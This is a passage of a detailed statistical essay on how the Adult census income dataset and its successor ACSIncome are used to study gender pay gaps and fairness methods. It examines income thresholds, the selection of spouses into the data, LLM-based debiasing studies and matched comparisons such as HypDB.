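An ArcGIS tutorial on addressing "gender bias in predicting salaries" is a useful case because it shows every step. The software trained several types of model on 80% of the training file and tested them on the rest. The best model predicted an income above $50,000 for 28.1% of men and 8.0% of women.

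Its built-in report scored this model on four measures. The model passed on demographic parity difference, with 0.20 against a required value below 0.25, but failed on demographic parity ratio, with 0.29 against a required 0.8. Adult's own labels, with a difference of 0.196 and a ratio of 0.36, would also have passed on the difference and failed on the ratio.

ArcGIS then asked the software for a model with an equalized odds ratio of at least 0.8. The software gave some training rows more weight than others and tried again. These are the results for the best model before and after:

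| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted above the line | 8.0% | 13.2% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Of those above the line, found | 55.7% | 78.8% | 71.7% | 65.3% |
| Of those below the line, wrongly predicted above | 1.3% | 5.1% | 7.4% | 7.1% |
| Correct overall | 93.4% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 84.4% |

The equalized odds ratio rose from 0.18 to 0.72, but the software reported that it could not build a fair model. The tutorial then lowered the required ratio to 0.70 and reran the training, and the software marked the same model as fair.

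The starting ratio of 0.18 is the model's false positive rate for women, 1.3%, divided by its rate for men, 7.4%. The tutorial wrongly explains it as women's odds of a true positive being 18% of men's. The correction brought the two rates closer by overestimating more women's incomes. It also reversed the equal opportunity gap, and the model now identifies 79% of the women above the income threshold and 65% of the men.

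These changes affect only the predictions. In the tutorial's data, 30.57% of men and 10.95% of women still earn above $50,000, and a company that set salaries would pay the same as before. The model's new parity gap of 11.8 points is smaller than the real gap mostly because the model predicts "above" for too few men, 25.0% against 30.57% in the data. It also predicts "above" for slightly too many women.

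The tutorial's copy of Adult also has a column of annual salaries in dollars that the original lacks. Four of the first five rows it prints are labeled "$50,000 or less" but list salaries between $55,388 and $78,591, so the labels were not based on these salaries. The tutorial did not use the column as a model input.

### Adult in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Adult to test new methods, now including large language models (LLMs). Because LLMs take text as input, researchers first turn each row into a written description of a person, such as a 39-year-old with a bachelor's degree who does clerical work for a state government. The LLM then predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000.

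*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight LLM-based methods of reducing bias with eight conventional ones. Most of the LLM methods change the examples in the prompt. One shows the model equal numbers of men and women with equal numbers of each label, another shows only women, and another flips the labels on some examples to weaken the link between sex and income. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The conventional methods ran on four standard kinds of classifier.

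The study ran six tests, including one on Adult by sex, and measured the gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Averaged over all six, the conventional methods were 48.3% to 59.6% better than the LLM on fairness, depending on the measure, and 11.1% better on accuracy. Stronger LLMs did not change the ranking. Training the LLM on the full table, instead of showing it a handful of examples, removed much of the difference but gave no significant advantage in fairness over the conventional methods. The study audits predictions and draws no conclusion about women's pay, and its averages do not show how large the gap was for Adult alone.

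Some LLM studies try to keep sex out of the prompt. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) describes each person's education, hours, occupation, capital gains and marital status and instructs the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which tested GPT-4o and three open models, drops the sex column. It asks the LLM for each person's income and, in a separate prompt, for their sex given that income, then uses both answers to adjust the predictions. If the relationship column stays in, it still reveals the sex of husbands and wives.

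Barach uses Adult as a test for hiring software. He treats an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance a job applicant, and trains a logistic regression on the data to stand in for an employer's screening system. He counts education, weekly hours and class of worker as merit, and sex, race and being 40 or over as protected traits. His auditing tool changes a person's protected traits to those of the favored group, runs the model again, and flags the decision if the model's output changes.

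The model's rate of positive predictions for women was 0.078 times its rate for men. Together with the reported difference of 17 points, this ratio implies positive predictions for about 18% of the men and 1.4% of the women. Barach flagged 8.0% of the 14,653 test decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that would have become acceptances, so most of the flagged decisions involved people who had benefited from their protected traits. Correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below four-fifths, because education and working hours differ between men and women.

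This is informative as an audit of that model, but it is not evidence about hiring, since the label records a past income and not an employer's decision. Barach himself says that the tool measures a model's reliance on protected traits and does not identify causes in the world. Yet he describes his stand-in as a system trained on biased historical outcomes, and so infers discrimination from a gap in the labels.

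### How the set-up changes the result

Barach's ratio of 0.078 and the ArcGIS tutorial's 0.29 both come from ordinary models trained on the same table, before any correction. The models differ, but the choice of columns probably explains much of the difference in ratios. The tutorial used nearly all the columns, including marital status and relationship, both of which Barach left out.

Nearly two-thirds of the women earning over $50,000 in the training file are wives. A model given the value "Wife" can identify many of them. Without it, the model can't distinguish a wife from other women with the same schooling and hours, and few women at any level of schooling earn over $50,000 often enough for the model to predict it. Leaving out marital status seems to have removed almost all women from the positive predictions here, although it may sound like a neutral simplification or even a fairer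 choice.

Deleting incomplete rows, as Zemel and colleagues did, changes the gender gap in the training file only slightly. It raises the share earning above $50,000 to about 31.4% of men and 11.4% of women, which widens the gap from 19.6 to 20.0 percentage points.

The make-up of the test set has a much bigger effect. Li and colleagues found that earlier papers reporting good results for LLMs had tested on artificially balanced samples, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of each label. Switching the LLM methods from realistic test data to balanced data improved their fairness scores by 36.2% to 138.4%.

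For demographic parity, the reason is clear without running an experiment. In a balanced sample from Adult, half of the women and half of the men earn more than $50,000. A perfect model has a parity gap of 19.6 points on the training file, but the same model would have a gap of zero on the balanced sample.

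## Rebuilding the data and moving the $50,000 threshold

Researchers can't move the income threshold in Adult, because Becker and Kohavi published only whether each person earned more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues suspected that many findings about fairness depended on that threshold. To test this, they had to find the same people in the 1994 survey and recover their incomes.

### Matching Adult to the survey

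Ding et al. downloaded the March 1994 round of the Current Population Survey through IPUMS CPS, which offers more than 400 fields for that round. Adult's notes don't give the survey's names for its columns, so they had to work out which survey field each one came from.

"Retiring Adult" traced Adult's fifteen columns (fourteen attributes and the label) back to the survey one at a time. For each column, the researchers searched for survey fields that might be its source and used the survey's documentation to translate the field's codes into Adult's categories. Then, for every row in Adult, they looked for the most similar person in the survey, comparing the new column and all the columns they had already identified. They accepted a field only if all 48,842 rows had a perfect match.

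This test gets harder to pass as more columns have to match together. Almost any field with plausible numbers could match on weekly hours alone. But if the field held hours worked last week and Adult's column held usual hours, a match that also included age, occupation and education would fail as soon as one 39-year-old clerk with a bachelor's degree had no counterpart with the same hours.

Thirteen columns matched IPUMS CPS in every row. The native-country column came very close, and it matched fully once Ding and colleagues recoded people born in Russia and Guyana as "unknown". Adult's notes list neither country, and the researchers could not explain why. They left out the survey weight, fnlwgt, because it matched none of the weights in IPUMS CPS exactly.

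The rebuilt table, called IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, 689 more than the original. "Retiring Adult" attributes the difference to the missing weight column, which was needed to apply Becker's condition that the weight be above 1. Some of the additional people may belong to the extra Hispanic households in the March sample, which had a weight of zero.

### Which income the rebuilt table contains

Ding, Hardt and colleagues did not identify the survey field behind the income column in either the paper or its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and uses. They wrote in the datasheet only that income is now available as continuous values as well as in the two categories.

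The field is almost certainly adjusted gross income (AGI). Kohavi's notes to his later table imply that Adult's label came from AGI, and the label is one of the thirteen columns that matched perfectly. Total person income would not have matched, because many husbands are labeled "above" only because their wives' pay is counted too.

The number of rows is further evidence that the rebuilt table did not select people by their own incomes. If it had, it would have gained most of the working wives missing from Adult, perhaps 9,000 of them, but it gained only 689 people in all.

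The dollar amounts in IPUMS Adult are therefore not individual pay. The mechanic and the clerk from earlier would appear as one mechanic with $55,000. The datasheet describes the data as reported by the people surveyed, which is true of age and education, but the Census Bureau simulated AGI.

Moving the threshold on these incomes can hide a gap as well as create one. The town from earlier has 100 couples like the mechanic and his wife, plus 100 single men and 100 single women who each earn $28,000. Using each person's own income, all of the men and half of the women earn more than $27,000, a gap of 50 points. A table built like IPUMS Adult leaves out the wives, and everybody who remains is above $27,000, so the gap is zero.

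### One pay gap at several thresholds

The threshold would matter even if every income in the table were a person's own. Suppose that men's median income is $30,000 and women's is $20,000, which are close to the real medians for people who worked full time all year in 1993. *Analysis of Income and Poverty Data*, a Census Bureau text, reports that women's median that year was 0.72 of men's. Suppose also that incomes are log-normal, so that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for both sexes. About two-thirds of the men then earn between $14,900 and $60,400.

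The share of a group with an income above a threshold t is

P(above t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m) / 0.7)

where m is the group's median and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For men at $50,000, (ln 50,000 − ln 30,000) / 0.7 is 0.73, and Φ(0.73) is 0.767, so 23.3% of men are above. The same formula gives the other figures:

| Threshold | Men above | Women above | Gap | Women's share ÷ men's share |
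|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 94.2% | 83.9% | 10 points | 0.89 |
| $25,000 | 60.3% | 37.5% | 23 points | 0.62 |
| $50,000 | 23.3% | 9.5% | 14 points | 0.41 |
| $75,000 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 7 points | 0.31 |

Each row uses the same pay data with a different threshold. At every rank, a woman earns two-thirds of what the man at the same rank among men earns. Yet the percentage-point gap between the shares of men and women above the threshold is more than three times as wide at $25,000 as at $75,000, and the ratio of women's share to men's falls steadily as the threshold rises.

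As the threshold rises from $25,000 to $50,000, the gap in points shrinks, which looks like an improvement for women, but the ratio gets worse. The same population passes the four-fifths rule at $10,000, where the ratio is above 0.8, but fails it badly at another threshold.

The gap in percentage points is widest with the threshold at about $24,500, the geometric mean of the two medians (the square root of their product). Most people earn close to that threshold, so a moderate difference in pay puts many women just below it and many men just above. At $50,000, most people of both sexes earn far less than the threshold, so the same difference changes fewer labels.

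The log-normal curve in the example undercounts very high earners, though this matters little at $25,000 or $50,000. *Gender income disparity in the USA* (2015), a study of IPUMS incomes, found that high incomes of both sexes follow a Pareto law, starting at a lower income for women. Under a Pareto law, the share of people above an income falls by the same proportion each time that income doubles. Under a log-normal curve, that share falls faster.

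### Three fairness methods at each threshold

Ding and colleagues used the continuous incomes in IPUMS Adult to relabel it at thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold they trained a gradient boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They measured the model's accuracy and the gaps between men and women in demographic parity and equal opportunity. Accuracy and both gaps varied substantially with the threshold.

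They then tried three ways of closing the gap, which act at different stages:

- Zemel's prototype method changes the data before training.
- ExpGrad changes the training itself. It retrains the classifier repeatedly with different weights on the rows until a combination of the results meets the fairness condition.
- Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and sets a different cut-off on its scores for each sex.

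Reaching parity or equal opportunity reduced the methods' accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A paper that tests a method on Adult alone would therefore report a small loss of accuracy from meeting these fairness criteria, and the loss would be larger for the same people with a threshold near the middle of their incomes.

The log-normal example suggests why. Suppose a model predicts every label correctly for 1,000 men and 1,000 women. At $50,000 it predicts "above" for 233 men and 95 women. To equalize the two numbers, it has to misclassify 138 people, by predicting "below" for men who earn more than the threshold, "above" for women who earn less, or some of each. Its accuracy falls by 6.9 points. At $25,000 it predicts "above" for 603 men and 375 women, so it has to misclassify 228 people and loses 11.4 points. Real models already make mistakes, so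 their losses differ from these, but closing a wider gap still takes more changed predictions.

The two fairness measures also conflicted more as the threshold rose. When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily. Suppose the perfect model in the example reaches parity only by turning down men. It selects every woman above the threshold, but only 62% of the men above it when the threshold is $25,000 and 41% when it is $50,000. These percentages are the ratios in the table, which fall as the threshold rises.

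Ding and colleagues chose the prototype method's settings at the $50,000 threshold and kept them for every other threshold, so some of its weakness elsewhere may come from poorly suited settings. The estimates of equal opportunity also become very uncertain at high thresholds, because few people earn more than the threshold. Of the 13,755 rows in the test file, only about 500 would be women above $50,000, and far fewer would be women above $70,000.

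### Why the model is more accurate for women

The threshold's position also explains why the logistic regression on the original Adult data was more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%). Ding and colleagues called this unusual, because models often do worse for historically disadvantaged groups.

The model makes a third fewer errors for women than always guessing "below" would. For men, its error rate, inferred from the two accuracy figures, is about 19%, which is nearly two-fifths fewer errors than always guessing "below" would make. The model therefore improves on that guess slightly less for women than for men, although its accuracy for women is more than 11 points higher.

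Most of that advantage would disappear at a lower threshold. In the log-normal example, always guessing the more common label at $50,000 is right for 90% of women and 77% of men. At $25,000 it is right for 63% of women and 60% of men.

### The 76th and 89th quantiles

Ding and colleagues wrote that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States in 1994, and the 89th percentile among women. This would mean that 76% of Americans with an income, and 89% of women with an income, had incomes of $50,000 or less.

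Both numbers match the shares in Adult. According to the donors' notes kept by the University of Toronto, 76.07% of the rows are labeled "$50,000 or less". Among women in the training file, the share is 89%. The quantiles therefore appear to describe Adult's sample, with its couples' incomes and missing wives, rather than the country.

Official figures for the population are different. *Total annual money earnings of persons 25 years old and over*, a table from the Census Bureau's income report for 1993, puts 16.3% of men and 4.1% of women at $50,000 or more. That places $50,000 at about the 84th percentile for men, the 96th for women and the 90th for both together. The table is labeled "earnings", but it counts 97% of men 25 and over as having some, so it must include pensions and other income.

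Some difference is expected because Adult includes only people who worked, while the official table also counts retirees. But this can't explain all of it. If six in ten women had jobs, including every woman with an income above $50,000, the share of working women above that threshold would still be between 6% and 7%, compared with 11% in Adult.

The paper's median income of $26,000 for 1994 seems to have the same origin. *Income, Poverty, and Valuation of Noncash Benefits* (DeNavas, Cleveland and colleagues, 1996) reports a median household income of $32,264 for that year. The 1993 table gives medians of $24,605 for men and $12,234 for women, so the median for all individuals would be well below $26,000.

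The correction strengthens the paper's main complaint about the $50,000 threshold, which was already rather extreme for women at the 89th quantile and is more extreme at the 96th.

### ACSIncome and the folktables package

Ding and colleagues' main contribution was a replacement for Adult. Their software package, folktables, downloads records from the American Community Survey (ACS) and turns them into prediction tasks. The Census Bureau sends the ACS to about 3.5 million households a year, and households are legally required to respond.

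ACSIncome is the package's income task. It includes people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week in the past year and had an income above $100. The national table for 2018 has 1,664,500 rows, and users can also build a table for any state or Puerto Rico in any year from 2014 to 2018. ACSIncome has ten attributes, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, marital status and sex. The standard label is again "above $50,000", but Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* page provides each person's income in dollars, so users can set any threshold.

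The rebuilt data fixes several of Adult's defects. Income is each person's own total, as reported in the survey, instead of a figure from a simulated tax return. Both spouses can be in the table, so the mechanic and his wife would each have a row, both below $50,000. The relationship column has one code for "husband or wife" and no longer reveals a spouse's sex. Occupation has over 500 categories, which separate surgeons from kindergarten teachers.

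The $50,000 threshold is also lower in real terms. Consumer prices rose by about 74% between 1993 and 2018, so $50,000 in ACSIncome is worth roughly what $29,000 was worth to the people in Adult. About 37% of the rows in ACSIncome are above the threshold, compared with 24% in Adult, which makes the newer task harder. On ACSIncome, always guessing "below" is right 63.1% of the time, a logistic regression 77.1% and a gradient boosted model 79.7%.

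ACSIncome still lacks much of what a pay analyst needs, including weeks worked per year, years of experience, number of children and employer. Its income measure includes pensions, interest and benefits along with wages, so a retired man with a large pension and a few hours of consulting counts as a high-earning worker. It also leaves out people who did no paid work during the year, so it can't show the pay that women lose by leaving work. Its rows do not link spouses.

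In the datasheet, Ding and colleagues repeated their disclaimer about research on inequality and added that anyone who wants the rows to represent the US population must apply the survey weights. They offered IPUMS Adult for replication only. Their fairness results on ACSIncome compare White and Black people and provide little information about men and women.

### Later changes to the filters and the threshold

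*Smallset Timelines* (2022), a paper about documenting how researchers clean their data, used ACSIncome as a test case and reported the results by sex. It took the 2015 records for California, Connecticut and Utah and varied the threshold and the filters. The filters were either the standard ones or a set that kept everyone over 16, including people who had not worked or had lost money, because a model might have to make predictions about them too.

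The standard filters remove more women than men in all three states:

| State | Women removed | Men removed | Median income, standard filters | Median income, everyone over 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 43% | 32% | $36,000 | $22,500 |
| Connecticut | 38% | 28% | $45,000 | $30,200 |
| Utah | 38% | 22% | $31,100 | $23,500 |

In California, 43.8% of the women who pass the standard filters had incomes above $36,000, compared with 29.4% of all women over 16. Both figures use the same survey and threshold, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from who is included. The filters exclude about 65,500 of the 153,500 women in the California data, and only about one in ten of those excluded had an income above $36,000.

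Women still make up 47% of the California rows after the standard filters, compared with 33% in Adult. Removing people who don't work changes the share of women much less than Becker's condition on AGI, which seems to have removed working wives.

*Smallset Timelines* also trained a logistic regression on each version of the data and measured each model's gaps between men and women. In Utah, the equal opportunity gap at $50,000 differed significantly from the gaps in the other three versions, which all used lower thresholds. It varied much less in Connecticut. The demographic parity gap differed significantly between versions in California, but not in the other two states. A researcher who used only the Connecticut data could reasonably have concluded that these choices hardly matter.

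Some researchers have dropped the threshold. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) predicts the logarithm of income on ACSIncome, because fairness results had proved sensitive to the cut-off. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) does the same with Californian data from 2018, but changes the filters to keep adults over 18 with any positive income and a recorded class of worker. It uses no survey weights and limits its claims to this filtered sample. Predicting income itself avoids the problem in the log-normal example, where the same pay difference produced a gap of 7, 14 or 23 points depending on the threshold. But both papers compare racial groups, so neither gives a figure for women.

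Studies of fairness between men and women still commonly use the fixed threshold. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), for example, uses the Californian part of ACSIncome with sex as the protected attribute. Its goal is to make predictions equally reliable for both groups, so that among people predicted to earn more than the threshold, the same share of men and women actually do. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average difference between those shares was about half a percentage point. The paper uses a single threshold, so it can't show whether the method works as well at others.

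Adult is still in use. *Where to Intervene* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on artificial data that protects people's privacy, uses both Adult and the Utah part of ACSIncome, which has 16,337 rows after cleaning. To simplify the data, it merges ACSIncome's occupations into six groups, compared with Adult's fourteen, so its version of ACSIncome has less detail on occupation than the dataset ACSIncome was meant to replace.

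## Matched comparisons of men and women in Adult

The men in Adult worked 42.4 hours a week on average and the women 36.4. Most of the men are husbands, but few of the women are wives. A matched comparison tries to remove such differences by comparing each woman with men who share her values on chosen covariates. Some matched comparisons remove nearly all of the 19.6-point gap and others remove hardly any of it. The results differ mostly because some analysts held marital status constant and others did not.

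### How matching works

In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders describe an imaginary university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine admits 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, regardless of sex. Since 800 of the women apply to medicine and 800 of the men to computer science, the university admits 24% of the women and 36% of the men. The raw gap is 12 percentage points, but there is no gap within either program.

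Something similar happened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu, 2018) analyzes an admissions table in which Berkeley accepted 46% of the men and 30% of the women. Holding department constant changed the figures to 27% for men and 32% for women, because women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. The table doesn't record applicants' qualifications, so even the second comparison is not conclusive.

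To match people in Adult, an analyst sorts the rows into groups with the same covariates, subtracts the women's share above the threshold from the men's within each group, and averages the differences:

matched gap = Σ P(x) × [P(above | man, x) − P(above | woman, x)]

P(x) is the share of all rows that fall in group x. Statisticians call the full expression the adjustment formula. It is the adjusted gap with each group weighted by P(x).

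The formula's result is the effect of sex on income only if two conditions hold. Each person has two possible outcomes, the income they would have as a man and the income they would have as a woman, and the data contain only one of them. The first condition, unconfoundedness, is that within each group these possible outcomes are unrelated to the person's actual sex. The men's incomes can then be used to estimate what the women would have earned as men. The second condition, overlap, is that every group contains both men and women.

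### Groups without a counterpart

Overlap often fails in real tables, and it fails quickly as covariates are added. Adult has 16 levels of education, 7 marital states, 14 occupations, 8 classes of worker, 6 household positions and 5 races. Those six columns allow 376,320 combinations, more than eleven times the number of rows in the training file. An analyst who also matches on age and hours will find that many people have no match.

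The usual remedy is exact matching, in which the analyst discards every group that lacks men or women and recalculates the weights on the remaining rows. The result describes only the people who had counterparts of the other sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, where every person is unique, no comparison is possible and the analyst will observe no discrimination, however much there was.

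Exact matching on Adult's relationship column should discard all 14,761 husbands and wives, because the column puts them in separate categories. The people left are never married, divorced, separated or widowed, along with a few whose spouses live elsewhere. Among them, 8.7% of the men and 4.7% of the women are above the threshold, a gap of 3.9 points before any finer matching.

Even this does not quite work, because one of the training file's few miscoded rows is a woman listed as a husband. Salimi and colleagues keep any group with at least one man and one woman. Applying their rule to the relationship column would keep the husbands and compare about 13,000 men with one woman. Husbands are 40.5% of the rows, so her income label alone would move the matched gap by 40.5 points. The husbands would add 18 points to the gap if she is below the threshold and subtract 22 if she is above it.

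### Matching on marriage alone

Merging husbands and wives into one group of spouses restores the overlap between men and women. This is the simplest matched comparison that Adult allows, and an analyst can do it by hand. YData gives the group sizes, and the shares of all men and all women earning above $50,000 give totals of 6,662 men and 1,179 women. Subtracting the 5,918 husbands and 745 wives above that threshold leaves the men and women above it who are not in the spouse group. Those remaining counts are approximate only because of the three miscoded rows.

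| | Men | Above | Women | Above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with a spouse | 13,193 | 5,918 (44.9%) | 1,568 | 745 (47.5%) | −2.7 points |
| Everyone else | 8,597 | 744 (8.7%) | 9,203 | 434 (4.7%) | 3.9 points |
| All | 21,790 | 6,662 (30.6%) | 10,771 | 1,179 (10.9%) | 19.6 points |

Spouses make up 45.3% of the file and everyone else 54.7%, so the matched gap is 0.453 × (−2.7) + 0.547 × 3.9, or 0.9 points. Matching only on whether someone is a spouse removes 95% of the raw gap.

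The remaining gap depends on the weights, as it does for any adjusted gap:

| Weights taken from | Weight on spouses | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|
| The women | 14.6% | 3.0 points |
| The average of the two sexes | 37.6% | 1.5 points |
| The whole file | 45.3% | 0.9 points |
| The men | 60.5% | −0.1 points |

A spouse's label probably refers to the couple's income rather than personal income, so it should be much the same for husbands and wives however they divide the earnings. This is the main reason it would be wrong to conclude from any of these rows that men and women in the same marital position were paid about equally in 1993.

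Tax records suggest how unequal that division could be. An IRS study of returns by sex found that women received about 20% of the salaries on joint returns and 43% of those on other returns. A joint return has only one adjusted gross income, so the study divided it between the spouses in proportion to their earnings. If a couple had $60,000 in salaries and the wife received 20%, she earned $12,000 and her husband earned $48,000. Both would have the same label in Adult.

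The wives in the file are also a small and probably unusual group. They are 15% of the women, but the formula gives them 45% of the weight in the women's average, so each wife counts nearly five times as much as any other woman. This reweighting accounts for almost all of the rise in the women's average from 11% to 24%. The men's average falls from 31% to 25%.

The matched gap depends heavily on whose income the label records. As a rough calculation, if the column recorded each person's own income, and 20% of the husbands and 7% of the wives were above $50,000, which is about in line with official 1993 income figures for people with jobs, the gap among spouses would be 13 points instead of −2.7. With the same rows and weights, the matched gap would be about 8 points.

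The label is closest to personal income for people without a spouse at home, and among them men are nearly twice as likely as women to be above the threshold. This difference does not measure discrimination either, because the group mixes teenagers, widows in their sixties and divorced mothers, and its men and women differ in age, hours and occupation. But averaging it with the difference among spouses makes it seem smaller than it is.

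### HypDB

Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu built a program, HypDB, that automates comparisons of this kind. The "OLAP queries" in their title are summaries that business analysts request from databases, such as average delay by airline. In their opening example, American Airlines has a smaller share of late flights than United across four airports combined, but a larger share at each one. American flew mostly from airports where delays were rare, so an analyst who looked only at the overall average would choose the wrong airline.

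HypDB searches the table for covariates, tests whether the two groups differ on them, and rewrites the query so that it applies the adjustment formula with exact matching. It reports a total effect, which should include every route by which the airline (or a person's sex) influences the outcome, and a direct effect, which leaves out whatever passes through mediators. For Adult, Salimi and colleagues ran it on all 48,842 rows and obtained these shares above $50,000:

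| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Total effect | 0.23 | 0.25 | under 0.02 |
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The published table gives the raw difference as 0.29, evidently an error, since 0.30 minus 0.11 is 0.19. The total effect is still statistically significant (p < 0.001), as even a small difference usually is in a dataset this large. The p-value for the direct effect is between 0 and 0.004.

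Matching on marriage alone, with whole-file weights, gives 24% for women and 25% for men, very close to HypDB's total-effect figures of 23% and 25%. HypDB's other covariates seem to have added little.

HypDB also ranks attributes by their "responsibility" for the bias in a query. Marital status scored 0.58, education 0.13, capital gain 0.07, and weekly hours and age 0.04 each. It is tempting to conclude that marital status explains 58% of the income gap, but the measure does not involve income at all. It is

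responsibility of Z = [I(S; V) − I(S; V | Z)] ÷ (the same quantity summed over all attributes in V)

where S is sex, V is the whole set of covariates and mediators, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The top line simplifies to I(S; Z), the information that attribute Z by itself carries about sex. A score of 0.58 therefore means that marital status accounts for 58% of the summed associations between sex and the attributes HypDB chose. The score would be the same if every person in the table had the same income.

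A second ranking does take income into account. It ranks combinations of sex, attribute value and income by how much they contribute both to the link between sex and the attribute and to the link between the attribute and income. For marital status, the top combination was a married man earning more than $50,000, followed by a single woman earning less. For education, it was a man with a bachelor's degree earning more than $50,000, followed by a woman with some college earning less.

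Salimi and colleagues called the marital result surprising and looked for the reason. They noticed that Adult has many more married men than married women, and that its income column comes from adjusted gross income, which could be a household's income if a couple files jointly. They concluded that the dataset is inconsistent and "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination". They described adjusted gross income as the figure on a person's tax forms, when the Census Bureau had simulated it, but this error does not weaken their conclusion.

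Capital gain's place in the ranking is also a problem, because the Bureau's tax program assigned gains according to income. When an analyst compares men and women with the same capital gain, and that gain is one of the four most common, the shares above the threshold are identical by construction. People with these four gains make up 13% of everyone above the threshold in the training file.

### Adjusting for the "causes" of sex

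HypDB chooses its covariates by a rule from causal inference. To estimate the effect of one thing on another, it is enough to hold constant the direct causes of the first. This is sensible for flights, because the airport partly determines which airline operates a flight and also affects delays. Comparing airlines within each airport keeps the airport's effect from distorting the comparison.

Nothing the survey asked adults about, such as their marriage, schooling or job, could have caused their sex, so the list of causes for sex should be empty. Salimi and colleagues write that no covariates are needed when there are no causes. The total effect would then equal the raw gap of 19 points. They report less than 2 points, so HypDB must have adjusted for something. They name marital status, education and occupation as "mediators and covariates" without saying which are which.

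HypDB could have reached this result in two ways. Using only the rows of data, it first looks for causes of sex to adjust for. It does this by searching for pairs of attributes that are unrelated until sex is held constant, which is the pattern that two separate causes of sex would produce. If it finds only one apparent cause, it instead adjusts for every attribute closely tied to sex. In Adult these would include mediators, so the estimate would no longer be a total effect.

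The way people entered the table could produce misleading patterns of the first kind. Every married couple in the population had one husband and one wife, so knowing a person's marital status would have told you very little about their sex. In Adult, however, 89% of the spouses are men, compared with 48% of everyone else. YData puts the association between sex and marital status at 0.46, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one. A program given only the rows would therefore find that marital status appears to help determine sex.

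Race has a similar but weaker association with sex in Adult, at 0.12, even though a person's race does not affect their sex. Removing most wives from a sample would create such an association if marriage rates differed by race, and differences in employment would add to it.

The appendix to *Bias in OLAP Queries* describes how this happens in general. In a simulated dataset, peer pressure and anxiety both lead people to smoke but are otherwise unrelated. Among smokers alone they become related, because a smoker who felt no peer pressure is more likely to have been anxious. Inclusion in Adult corresponds to smoking in this example. It depended on sex and marriage together, so the two are related among the people included. HypDB can handle a common effect that appears as a column, but inclusion in Adult is not a column, since every person in the table was included. Salimi and colleagues assume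 that a table is a uniform sample from a larger population, and Adult does not meet that assumption.

A better argument for holding marital status constant does not require it to cause anything. If a person's chance of being in the table depended only on sex and marital status, the wives in the file would be a small but fair sample of working wives, and comparing them with husbands would undo the effect of the selection. For Adult, the argument also requires that the tax program left wives out regardless of their pay, which is probably false because some couples are likely to have named the main earner as head. It further requires that the label recorded each spouse's own income, which is almost certainly false.

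### Conditional discrimination

Seven years before HypDB, Žliobaitė and colleagues criticized methods such as massaging, which aim to remove the whole gap between men and women. They argued that if part of the gap comes from a legitimate difference such as working hours, closing all of it would assign men lower salaries than women who work the same hours. They called this reverse discrimination and proposed removing only the part of the gap that a chosen "explanatory" attribute could not account for.

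They split the raw gap in two. For each value x of the explanatory attribute, they took the midpoint between the men's and the women's rates as the rate that both should have had:

fair rate(x) = ½ × [P(above | man, x) + P(above | woman, x)]

explainable part = Σ [P(x | man) − P(x | woman)] × fair rate(x)

They called the rest of the raw gap bad discrimination. In a second version of the university, medicine admits 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science admits 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, the university admits 19% of the women and 41% of the men, a gap of 22 points. If each program admitted both sexes at the midpoint of its two rates, 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science, the gap would be 12 points. The other 10 points are bad discrimination, which is also the gap within each program.

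Some algebra shows that this remainder is a matched gap too, with weights halfway between the men's distribution and the women's:

bad discrimination = Σ ½ × [P(x | man) + P(x | woman)] × [P(above | man, x) − P(above | woman, x)]

For marriage in Adult's training file, the unexplained gap is the 1.5 points shown in the table of weights above. This method treats 18.2 of the 19.6 points as explainable, but those 18.2 points mostly reflect the fact that wives were removed from the sample and their pay was added to their husbands' labels.

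Žliobaitė and colleagues chose the midpoint because they pictured a decision-maker who scores each candidate fairly, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women. The bias then changes the decision only for people near the cut-off, in roughly equal numbers of each sex. That could describe a university or a lender, but no single decision-maker sets the incomes in Adult. A clerk's income depends on many decisions by employers and the clerk and, if he is a husband, by his wife and her employer.

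They also seem to have misread the income column. Their summary of Adult gives "annual income (K$)" as 10.9 for women, 30.4 for men and 23.9 overall, but these are the percentages of people with incomes above $50,000. The mistake affects their example of a classifier that would give everyone an average income of about $20,000, but not their experiments, which use the label correctly.

Žliobaitė and colleagues used 15,696 rows and tested each of the other columns in turn as an explanation for the income gap between men and women. Race explained none of the gap. Class of worker, education, occupation, capital loss and native country explained little of it, age and weekly hours explained some, and marital status and relationship explained a great deal. The researchers considered age and hours perfectly valid reasons for different incomes. They doubted that relationship was an acceptable explanation,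 because "wife" and "husband" give nearly the same information as sex, and left the question to lawyers.

The result for occupation is odd. The paper lists it among the columns only weakly related to gender, but later leaves it out of another experiment because it is exceptionally highly correlated with gender. YData's report supports the second description, with an association of 0.43, nearly as high as for marital status. A covariate explains a gap only if it is related to both sex and the outcome in the same direction. Adult's broad occupation categories separate clerks from mechanics, but neither job often paid $50,000 in 1993, and the categories that often did, managers and professionals, include many women.

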